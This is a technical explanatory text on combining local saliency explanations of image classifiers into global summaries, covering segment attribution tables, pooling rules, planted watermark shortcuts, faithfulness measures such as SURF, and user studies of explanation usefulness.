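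The choice of denominator also reversed the ranking of rivers and seas when Hinns and Martens replaced the water with grass in photographs of rowing boats. Rivers accounted for 55.1% of the class changes and seas for 44.9%, but replacing a sea changed the class more often (71.5% of the time) than replacing a river (68.8%). Rivers accounted for more of the changes only because the model found about 1.3 times as many rivers as seas.

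Both rates may be too high, because repainting alone may change the class. In one picture, the inpainting model also altered the faces of the people in the boat and added text on top of the grass. Hinns and Martens say that such damage is hard to detect automatically. They saw less of it when the region was small and the inpainting model had no text prompt, as with the watermarks. They do not report a test that replaces the water with different water, which would have shown how often repainting alone changes the class.

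A table can also break the counts down by position. When 25% of the images had watermarks, spread evenly over the corners, 29.6% of the class changes came from the bottom left, 25.9% from the top left and 22.2% from each of the right-hand corners. Hinns and Martens see a slight skew to the left that deserves further analysis. Counts of 8, 7, 6 and 6 out of 27 class changes would give these percentages, so the skew may be a difference of only two or three images.

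### Segment attribution tables

Editing every region and reclassifying the image takes time, and for many images no edit changes the class. In 2025, Hinns and Martens proposed segment attribution tables, which use saliency maps instead and apply the calculation from *Global Saliency* to every named region. For region $j$ of image $i$, the table records the region's name and the absolute value of its mean saliency, $s_{ij}=|m_{ij}|$. It can also record the region's position, area and total saliency.

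The method averages the pixel scores in a region before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative scores cancel out. If half of a region's pixels score 0.4 and the other half −0.4, the region scores 0. Hinns and Martens intend this, because it ranks a region with a consistent effect above one with noisy scores. But it can also hide a region that contains strong evidence both for and against the class. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so a region that counts strongly against "horse" scores as high as one that counts just as strongly for it.

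Using the mean rather than the total favours small regions with concentrated saliency. For example, a tag of 480 pixels with a mean of 0.02 ranks above a horse of 40,000 pixels with a mean of 0.005, although the tag's total is 9.6 and the horse's is 200. The mean is better for finding watermarks, but it doesn't measure how much of the output a region accounts for.

Because saliency is often highest at the edges of a region, Hinns and Martens enlarge each mask by two pixels in their ImageNet experiment. This hardly changes the area of a horse's mask, but it would increase the area of a 60-by-8-pixel tag's mask by 60%.

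The table also ranks the regions within each image, with 1 for the highest score. Ranks make images with stronger and weaker saliency maps easier to compare. Hinns and Martens then combine the scores or ranks in one of two ways. Relative aggregation averages a name's scores over the images in which the name occurs. Absolute aggregation averages over all images and gives the name a score of zero where it is missing. For ranks, a missing name comes one place after the last region in the image. If $n_l$ of the $N$ images contain one region each with the name $l$, and $T_l$ is the sum of their scores, then

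$$\text{relative}(l)=\frac{T_l}{n_l},\qquad \text{absolute}(l)=\frac{T_l}{N}=\text{relative}(l)\times\frac{n_l}{N}$$

This is the same relationship as between the two columns of the watermark table.

### The four photographs by name

Averaging scores across the four horse photographs by position hid the watermark. Averaging by region name gives the same relative means as the correct grouping by appearance, 0.325 for the watermark and 0.233 for the grass. The absolute means are $(0.30+0.35)/4=0.1625$ for the watermark and $(0.20+0.25+0.25)/4=0.175$ for the grass, so the grass scores higher. The table also gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and tied regions each get the average of their places.

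| Name | Images | Relative mean | Absolute mean | Relative rank | Absolute rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 4 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Watermark | 2 | 0.325 | 0.1625 | 1.75 | 2.38 |
| Grass | 3 | 0.233 | 0.175 | 2.33 | 2.75 |
| Sky | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 3.00 | 3.25 |

Both means are valid. The relative mean measures how much the watermark matters in the images that contain it, while the absolute mean measures how much it matters across the whole set. With these scores, watermarks would have to appear in more than 54% of the images to have a higher absolute mean than the grass. At the PASCAL VOC rate of one in five, their absolute mean would be only 0.065. Someone looking for rare shortcuts should therefore start with the relative mean and report how many images contain the region, so that readers can also calculate the absolute mean.

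The watermark places ahead of the grass by absolute ranks but behind it by absolute means. The penalty for a missing name depends on how many regions the photograph has. The watermark is missing from two photographs with two regions each, so it takes third place in both. The grass is missing from one photograph with three regions, so it takes fourth place there. The order therefore depends partly on how finely the segmentation model divided each photograph.

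### Pooling rules for words and table columns

Explaining text classifiers raised the same problem earlier, because words repeat across documents as region names do across images. LIME scores a word by the square root of its summed weights, which favors frequent words. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) compares this rule with two others. One averages a word's weights over the documents that contain it, and the other reduces LIME's score for words that matter to many classes. The paper tests each rule by deleting the highest-ranked words from every document and measuring the drop in the classifier's output.

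LIME's rule did only slightly better than deleting words at random, partly because it ranks common words such as "the" too high. The average did best at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and the third rule did best at sorting posts into 20 newsgroups. The result matters for segment attribution tables because absolute aggregation divides every sum by the same $N$, so it always ranks names in the same order as LIME's rule. The effect is probably weaker for images because a list of twelve chosen names has few uninformative ones. Sky and grass can be as common as "the", but a large background region may really influence the classifier.

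Averages have the opposite weakness, as Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, point out. A word that occurs once and happens to seem important gets the highest possible score. They propose a compromise for methods that flag each occurrence as important or not. Let $h_l$ be a name's share of all flagged occurrences, $r_l$ its share of all unflagged ones, and $\alpha$ the assumed probability that a flag is right. The score is

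$$q(l)=\frac{h_l}{\alpha}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)r_l$$

Mor and colleagues developed the formula for text, but it works just as well for region names. The following invented example uses $\alpha=0.5$:

| Name | Found in | Flagged in | Share flagged | $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 900 images | 30 images | 3% | 0.10 |
| Watermark | 50 images | 25 images | 50% | 0.86 |
| Teddy bear | 1 image | 1 image | 100% | 0.04 |

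The sky ranks first by number of flags, and the teddy bear ranks first by flags per occurrence. The compromise score ranks the watermark first by a wide margin.

A single number per name can also hide how the scores vary. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) compared four summaries of the same scores for a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by average size, with 0.73 against 0.43 for hours worked per week. But capital gains were among the three most important features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital losses ranked eighth by average size but second by range, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, because a few people had extreme values.

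The range would also reveal a rare watermark, but it can depend on a single image. Okeson and colleagues therefore also suggest a "typical range", from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If a watermark appeared on 4.9% of the images and the rest scored zero, the typical range would be 0. Seven developers who saw all four summaries found them useful and became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped. The developers also worried about how long comparing the summaries would take.

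### Ranks and significance tests

Hinns and Martens present some of their tables as critical difference diagrams, which place each name at its average rank and join names with a bar if their scores do not differ significantly. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares each pair of names by ordering their score differences on every image by size and checking whether the large ones mostly favour the same name. Twelve names form 66 pairs, so a few would look significant by chance. The Holm correction compensates by requiring a p-value below 0.05/66, or about 0.0008, for the pair with the smallest p-value, 0.05/65 for the next, and so on.

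The average ranks depend on which region names are included. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with classifiers ranked over 108 datasets. Replacing one weaker classifier with another reversed the order of two others and made the difference between them significant, even though their results stayed the same.

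The same can happen in the four photographs. Suppose someone adds "tail" to the list, and it scores 0.10 in images 2 and 4. The missing watermark then drops from third to fourth place in both images. Its average rank becomes 2.88, behind grass at 2.75, even though no watermark or grass score has changed. Average ranks also ignore the size of the differences between scores. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues recommend ordering items by a measure that does not depend on the other items. The relative and absolute means already meet this condition.

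Hinns and Martens first used these diagrams to explain VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, with 100 hand-picked images each of Chihuahuas, fire engines and zebras. For Chihuahuas, the most important regions were all part of the face, with the eyes ranked first and no significant difference between the ears and head. Six saliency methods largely agreed on the order, but Hinns and Martens warn that this agreement can be misleading because the diagrams use absolute aggregation. A name that the segmentation model often misses ranks low whatever the saliency method, so a significant difference between two names may just mean that one is easier to detect. To make this visible, the diagrams show the relative rank and the number of images beside each name.

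### Biased and less biased classifiers

Hinns and Martens compared two networks of the same design on the action photographs. They trained the first on the original images. For the second, they added some of the test images, which show the actions in other surroundings, and randomly cropped and flipped the pictures. The six tables of results cover climbing, diving and fishing. In all three classes, the second network relied more on the person than the first did, and generally less on rock, water and sea. But it still relied heavily on the background, and "person" ranked first in only one table.

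The tables therefore changed in the expected direction when the training data changed. But cropping and flipping could have contributed to the change, and Pfau and colleagues found that average saliency isn't always comparable between networks. The second problem doesn't affect the order of names within each table.

Scores for named regions can also show that a suspected shortcut does not explain a model's errors. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) examines CLIP, the image-and-text model, on a benchmark of animal photographs where CLIP's errors had been attributed mainly to unusual backgrounds. The method groups related parts of an image, measures how CLIP's output changes when it masks each group, and uses Grounded SAM to name regions. The errors turned out to have other causes, including viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. *Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory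 Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2025) similarly groups scores for medical scans by the organs or tissues that the model itself outlines.

### The watermark experiment

The experiment in which Hinns and Martens watermarked a varying share of the zebra training images also tested how rare a shortcut can be before the table misses it. They made a table for each network from a fully watermarked test set. (Presumably only the zebras in it had watermarks, since a network that relied on nothing else classified every image correctly.)

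The watermark stood out in the tables from a share of about 15%, when the accuracy figures still looked fairly normal. Even at 25%, accuracy on clean and watermarked test images differed by only 3.6 percentage points, but the gap grew to 50 points as the share increased further. Over the same span, the watermark's average rank improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5. The PASCAL VOC rate falls between the two thresholds.

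The tables changed with the share of training images that had a watermark, which is good evidence that they reflect what the networks learned. A watermark's sharp edges might attract saliency in any network, but the test images were always the same, so the edges alone would not explain the change. The 15% threshold is less certain, since it appears to come from only one network at each share. "Eyes" ranked high throughout, as expected, because most zebras had no watermark and the networks still had to learn what zebras look like.

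The test set made the watermark easier to find than it would be in practice. Watermarks were rare in the training data but common in the images used for the tables. Someone with only the original data would rarely see them. Relative aggregation could still work, with fewer images to average, but absolute aggregation probably could not. In an example table, the relative means are 0.0135 for "watermark" and 0.0051 for "mane". If only 15% of the images had watermarks, the absolute mean for "watermark" would be 0.0020. "Mane" would then score higher if the model found a mane in more than 40% of the images.

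### Testing a suspicion and finding a surprise

Hinns and Martens knew to look for the watermark. Before the experiment, they replaced "neck", the least important of their twelve region names for zebras, with "watermark". With the original list, the table would have had no row for the shortcut at any share. The experiment therefore shows that the table can confirm a suspected watermark, but not that it can reveal one nobody suspects. The counterfactual frequency tables also relied on this knowledge, since the segmentation model received the prompt "watermark" for every image.

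Hinns and Martens reply that prompts are optional, because DINO-X can choose the regions itself and keep those that pass a confidence threshold. According to *DINO-X* (2024), a trained "universal object prompt" lets the model detect any object, and a small language model can then name what it finds. But the watermark experiment did not use this mode, so it doesn't show whether an unprompted model would outline a faint watermark, or what the model would call it.

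DINO-X also names parts of objects less accurately than an earlier model called Osprey, and most rows in the zebra and Chihuahua tables are parts, such as eyes and ears. On a test that compares the words in a model's name for a region with those in the correct name, DINO-X scores 39.4% for parts and Osprey 52.7%. For whole objects, DINO-X scores 41.2% and Osprey 38.2%. Free naming can also split one kind of region across several rows, such as "watermark", "logo" and "white text", as clustering can.

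A researcher can get names without a list by having another model describe the images first. *SPELUNKA* (2026) does this to find unexpected associations in vision-language models. A captioning model describes each image, a language model extracts the objects, attributes and settings from the caption, and a clustering step merges names with the same meaning, such as "television" and "TVs". This produces labels for whole images, not regions, but the names could serve as prompts for a segmentation model. They would cover more than a researcher's twelve guesses, but they would still be limited to what the captions mention.

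An unprompted table would also inherit the limits of the saliency maps. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts in image data and tested three types of explanation, including saliency maps. None was effective when the user did not know the shortcut in advance, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps sometimes also pointed to a shortcut that the classifier did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may nevertheless detect unknown shortcuts, but also notes that researchers have no agreed way to compare explanation methods. Combining many maps by name can average out random errors, but not an error that recurs in every map. A blur over the whole background also has no region of its own to name.

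## How local fidelity and user preference relate to the quality of the combined explanation

Researchers usually judge local explanations by fidelity or user preference. Insertion and deletion tests measure fidelity by checking whether an explanation ranks the regions of one image correctly, and in preference studies people choose the picture they find clearest. An aggregated explanation is a broader claim about the classifier, for example that it relies on watermarks to recognise horses, and its quality depends on whether that claim is true. Good results on either measure can't establish this, because neither tests the step that matches regions across images.

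### Scrambling the groups

Write $T(f,x_i,s_i)$ for the insertion result of classifier $f$ on image $x_i$ when the regions have scores $s_i$. The average fidelity over $n$ images and the average score of group $g$ are

$$\bar T=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i T(f,x_i,s_i),\qquad \bar s_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{c(i,j)=g}s_{ij}$$

where $n_g$ is the number of regions in the group. The correspondence $c$ appears only in the second formula. One could therefore assign every region to a random group without changing the average fidelity at all.

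Suppose a naming model mixes up the names of regions within each of the four horse photographs. It swaps the names of the head and the grass in images 2 and 4, swaps those of the watermark and the sky in image 3, and gives all three regions of image 1 the wrong names.

| Name | Average with correct names | Average with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.425 | 0.263 |
| Watermark | 0.325 | 0.225 |
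| Grass | 0.233 | 0.417 |
| Sky | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The scrambled table ranks the grass first and the watermark last. The insertion, deletion and preference results don't change, because the masks, region scores and highlighted pictures are the same as before. Such a thorough mix-up is unlikely, but milder ones are common. About one in six of the part names that GEPC copied between images was wrong.

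### Noise, shared errors and mixed groups

Averaging reduces some errors in local scores and preserves others. If the errors are independent across images and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average over $n$ images has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma=0.2$ and 100 images, that is 0.02.

Mediocre local explanations can produce a sound combined explanation. Suppose the correct scores are 0.425 for the head and 0.325 for the watermark in every photograph, and the scoring method adds independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The method would rank the two regions in the wrong order in about 36% of the photographs, which would hurt its insertion and deletion results. The averages over 100 photographs would be in the wrong order only about one time in 5,000.

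Errors are rarely fully independent, however. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the typical error of the average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

With $\rho=0.1$, this is 0.066 for 100 images and still 0.063 for a million. An error that is the same in every image does not shrink. If a method hides regions with a green fill that resembles grass, the score for grass is too low in each photograph and the average is too low by the same amount, even though adding images makes it look more precise.

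Taking absolute values turns random noise into an upward error shared across explanations. If a region's correct score is zero and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average absolute score approaches 0.16 instead of zero. Segment attribution tables average the saliency over a region before taking the absolute value, which removes much of the noise from large regions but less from small ones. If pixel errors were independent, the mean over a 480-pixel tag would vary about nine times as much as the mean over a 40,000-pixel horse. Neighbouring pixels usually have related errors, so the difference is probably smaller, but it would still make small regions look more important than they are.

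Perfect region scores can also give a misleading aggregate if the groups are mixed. If 80% of the regions in a group are watermarks with an average score of 0.325 and 20% are patches of sky with 0.05, the group's average is

$$0.8\times0.325+0.2\times0.05=0.27$$

This error of 0.055 is nearly three times the typical error of 0.02 from the noisy method with correct groups. The watermarks would still rank above the grass at 0.233, but not if their share of the group fell below two thirds.

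Users can even prefer explanations that all share the same error. They might like a method that always outlined the largest object as much as they liked EAC, but its combined explanation would omit the watermark no matter how many photographs it covered.

### Readable heatmaps and useful groups

When Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to group saliency maps, they saw that the quality of individual maps did not always match the quality of the groups. On photographs of faces, maps that people could read easily did not necessarily produce useful groups. On synthetic pictures of a small red square against a plain background, maps that looked worse often produced very good groups. They conclude that maps have to be consistent within a group and different between groups. They observed this while tuning the method and did not measure a correlation.

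On most of the other datasets, SpRAy worked best with scores from deep inside the network. People can't view these scores as meaningful heatmaps, so participants in a preference study could not have evaluated them.

Delzer and Bender also tested whether SpRAy's groups were good enough to repair a classifier. In most of their datasets, a shortcut such as background brightness matched the label in 98% of the images in at least one class. A network trained on the squares correctly classified 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but only 51.1% of a test set without it.

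They then applied four repair methods that need to know which images contain the shortcut:

- Deep Feature Reweighting retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and shortcut.
- Group DRO continues training with more weight on the combinations that the network gets wrong.
- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that separates images with and without the shortcut, and removes it.
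- RR-ClArC uses the same direction but retrains the network with a penalty for responding to it.

Delzer and Bender ran each method once with the correct labels and once with SpRAy's. The table gives the improvement in percentage points, averaged across the four methods. Accuracy is the average over the combinations of class and shortcut. "Symmetric" means that the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the images in both classes, and "asymmetric" means that it did so in only one class.

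| Images | Lowest accuracy of SpRAy's labels in any combination | Improvement, correct labels | Improvement, SpRAy's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 81.8% | 16.8 | 18.7 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 98.4% | 14.1 | 10.0 |
| Faces with a watermark, symmetric | 20.0% | 10.8 | 7.5 |
| Tissue samples, asymmetric | 64.5% | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Ovarian follicles | 63.4% | 7.1 | 1.7 |

Over all five datasets, the improvement is 10.6 points with correct labels and 7.8 with SpRAy's. The comparison favors SpRAy because it leaves out four dataset versions for which SpRAy gave no usable set of labels. The numbers are also noisy. SpRAy's labels for the symmetric squares were almost identical to the correct ones, yet they gave a larger improvement. Delzer and Bender attribute such fluctuations to the validation sets, most of which had only two images of each rare combination, too few to choose the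 best version of a repaired network.

Repairing a classifier is a practical test of an aggregated explanation, but a repair can succeed even when the groups are wrong. In the face dataset, most of the images SpRAy assigned to one rare combination did not belong there, but the repairs still achieved about 70% of the improvement achieved with correct labels.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), the most consistent repair method, works on individual images without grouping them. It edits each image until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If only the watermark has changed, the edited image keeps its old label and joins the training data. CFKD had the best average accuracy in six of the nine dataset versions, and on the symmetric squares it raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. Local explanations can therefore be enough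 to fix a shortcut if someone reliable checks each one. In the experiments, the teacher was another network, which Delzer and Bender had trained on unbiased data. It checked four edits per image, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000 images. A person spending ten seconds on each edit would need about 11 hours to check that many.

### Tests of the aggregated explanation

Researchers have several ways to test an aggregate more directly. The table compares them with the two usual measures of local explanations.

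| Test | Would scrambling the groups change the result? | Errors that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | No | Any mistake in matching regions |
| Preference for single explanations | No | Mistakes in scoring or matching |
| Finding a planted shortcut | Yes | Missing shortcuts that are rarer, fainter or less expected |
| Coverage of held-out images | Usually | Names that are wrong in a consistent way |
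| Predicting class scores from concepts | Yes | Concepts that people misunderstand |
| People predicting the classifier's output | Yes, if they rely on the aggregate | Mistakes about features that the test images lack |

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut in the training data gives researchers a known answer to check the explanation against. Adebayo and colleagues added a text tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They then added the same signal to images the classifier had assigned to other classes, and counted the classifier as defective if it moved more than 85% of them into the marked class. A normal classifier could move at most 10%, whichever signal and class they tested.

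Four saliency methods highlighted the tag whether or not the classifier relied on it. The table uses the structural similarity index to show how closely the maps for tagged dog photographs resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and anything above 0.75 counts as high.

| Saliency method | Classifier relies on the tag | Classifier ignores the tag |
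|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The difference was larger for the hand X-rays, at 0.09 to 0.21, but the maps for normal classifiers still partly resembled the ideal map. Averaging can't remove this error because the maps share it. A table built from such maps could give "tag" a high score for both classifiers, so a high score is hard to interpret without a comparison classifier known to ignore the tag. In Hinns and Martens's watermark experiment, the networks with few watermarked training images came close to being such a comparison.

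With the blur, the similarity for defective classifiers was only 0.13 to 0.35 across the three datasets. Adebayo and colleagues also found that ACE's segmentation step isolated the planted tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the planted stripes and blur. At that rate, if a tag appeared on 10 of ACE's 50 images, the clustering step would receive only two or three isolated tags, and better region scores could not recover the rest.

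A harder test is whether maps can raise suspicion when the images contain no tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of defective and normal classifiers on clean images. In the tag experiments, the maps differed for three of the four methods, with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak by their own rule of thumb. However, a reviewer would not know from this difference to look for a tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* proposes a test for unknown shortcuts that can compare explanations of any type.

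Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, and some saw TCAV scores for named concepts. A control group saw only the predictions.

Participants who did not know about possible shortcuts gave the defective classifier a median rating of 3 with each type of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Participants who knew what to look for gave it a median rating of 2 with TCAV, 3 with the other explanations and 4 without any. TCAV already aggregates over the images of a class, and its concepts have names. The study therefore gives some support to named summaries, but only for confirming a suspicion.

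An aggregate can also find a planted shortcut and even so be wrong about other features. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green at random, and the network classified every test image correctly without relying on colour. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers.

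This happened because TCAV combines the images by counting how often a concept raises the class score. It ignores the size of the increase, so a tiny effect in every image counts as much as a large one. The local scores did reflect the difference in size, as they were smaller for colour than for orientation. Schrouff and colleagues replaced the count with an average of a new local score, Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). ICS moves gradually from an uninformative input, such as a blank image, to the real one and adds up how much the change in the concept's direction contributes to the output. The average was close to zero for colour and clearly different from zero for orientation.

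The same problem appeared on photographs of objects pasted onto random scenes, in a comparison between a network for which a concept mattered and one for which it did not. Their TCAV scores should have differed by about 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one, which should push the output up and down equally often, should score about 0.5. In the last layer of a ResNet-50, the median difference was close to 0 or 1 for all six concepts tested.

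Planted shortcuts can also lead researchers to count a real discovery as a failure. In one set of tissue images, Delzer and Bender wanted SpRAy to separate images from two hospitals by their colour tint. SpRAy instead grouped a few images that had a black bar across them. The bar appeared in only one class, so the network may have used it, but Delzer and Bender could not check because they had no correct labels for the bar.

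### Coverage and completeness

GEPC's rules can be tested on held-out images, where randomly scrambling the part names would usually lower the rules' coverage. A consistent mistake, such as swapping "beak" and "tail" in every image, would not change which images each rule covers.

Other researchers test whether the concepts account for the classifier's whole output. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that many such tests are flawed. They reject deletion tests altogether, since nobody knows how to remove a concept completely without affecting others. They also cite research that concealed a model's dependence on an undesirable feature by altering its behaviour on unrealistic inputs, like those that deletion creates.

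Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), leaves the images unchanged and predicts every class score from the explanation. For a network that summarises an image in one feature vector $h$, the predicted score for class $i$ is

$$\hat y_i=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{i,k}\,P_{i,k}(h)$$

where $P_{i,k}(h)$ is the strength of concept $k$ in the image and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for the class. SURF then converts the predicted and actual scores into probabilities $\hat p_i$ and $p_i$ and computes

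$$\text{error}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$$

averaged over the test images. Zero means that the probabilities are identical. A second version measures the error in the raw scores. Since each importance is a single number for a whole class, SURF tests part of the aggregate, which insertion and deletion do not. Scrambling the concepts in each image would also pair the strengths with the wrong importances and generally increase the error.

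To test the SURF measure, Kumar and Ahuja started with a perfect explanation, taken directly from the network's final layer, and made it progressively more random. SURF's error rose from 0 to 0.862 when they randomised the importances and to 0.883 when they randomised the concepts too. An older measure still rated the explanation with random importances as perfect, because it doesn't use the importances. Even SURF's predictions matched the network's top class for 97.5% of the images with random importances, so matching the top class is weak evidence that an explanation is good.

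They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that classifies objects, with five concepts per class:

| Method | SURF error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven is faithful.

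Whether MCD or HU-MCD ranks higher depends on the measure. Participants in HU-MCD's user study matched its regions to concepts more than twice as accurately as MCD's, and HU-MCD also did better on a deletion test. HU-MCD scores better on SURF when both methods find only a few concepts, but MCD overtakes it as the number grows. The concepts that people recognise most easily do not always best predict the classifier's output.

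SURF may be too strict for some purposes. Most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images of that class, but SURF also applies them to images of other classes, where they fit poorly. Kumar and Ahuja name this as one reason for the large errors. Someone who only wants to know what the classifier uses in horse photographs may not need concepts for "horse" that also work on pictures of boats. A low error also would not show that people understand the concepts correctly, because SURF's result would be the same even if someone named a cluster of watermarks "head".

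### Predicting the classifier's output

If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict what it will do. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, who each saw 40 pictures and predicted whether an ImageNet classifier would label each one "zebra". All participants received basic facts about the classifier, including its accuracy and some training images. One group saw no explanations. The second saw an aggregated explanation, which showed how strongly six concepts, such as "striped", "animal" and "savannah", affected the class in general. The third saw the same aggregated explanation and the concept scores for each picture.

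| Explanations | Participants | Correct predictions | Agreement between participants (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 69% | 0.35 |
| Aggregated | 28 | 65% | 0.28 |
| Aggregated and local | 23 | 82% | 0.60 |

(Kappa is 0 if people agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree.)

The aggregated explanation did not help and may have done slight harm, although the p-value for the difference from no explanation (0.03) was not corrected for multiple comparisons. Adding local explanations helped most with pictures the classifier got right, where accuracy was 84% with them and 66% in each of the other groups. For pictures the classifier got wrong, accuracy was 74% with local explanations and 68% in the other groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

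This does not make local explanations better in general. Schrouff and colleagues point out that the task is about single images, many of them unusual. Knowing that a classifier generally relies on stripes is little help with an image of a cross between a donkey and a zebra. Also, no group received local explanations alone, so it is unclear from the study whether the aggregate added anything to them. Some participants in the third group said they used the aggregate to decide how much weight to give each local score.

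The local scores may also have revealed the classifier's prediction. ICS measures how much concepts contribute to the "zebra" output, so its scores tend to be near zero when that output is low. In one example, the classifier did not predict "zebra" and all six scores were zero. Some participants wondered whether they could read such scores as a negative prediction. If they did read them that way, part of the improvement came from inferring the prediction from the scores rather than from understanding how the classifier reached it.

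Other studies also suggest that people can find an explanation informative without being able to use it. Adebayo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. In a large 2021 study by Giang Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

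In a fairer test of an aggregate, participants would answer questions about many images at once, such as how far accuracy would fall if someone removed all the watermarks. None of these studies includes such a question, and none compares an explainer like EAC with an aggregated table on the same classifier. To make that comparison, researchers could plant a watermark in a known share of the training images and compute EAC scores for several hundred photographs. One group of participants would see the individual explanations, and another would see a table of the same scores grouped by region name. Both groups would try to identify the shortcut and predict the effect of removing it. Asking them to rate the explanations too would show whether people do better with the ones they prefer.
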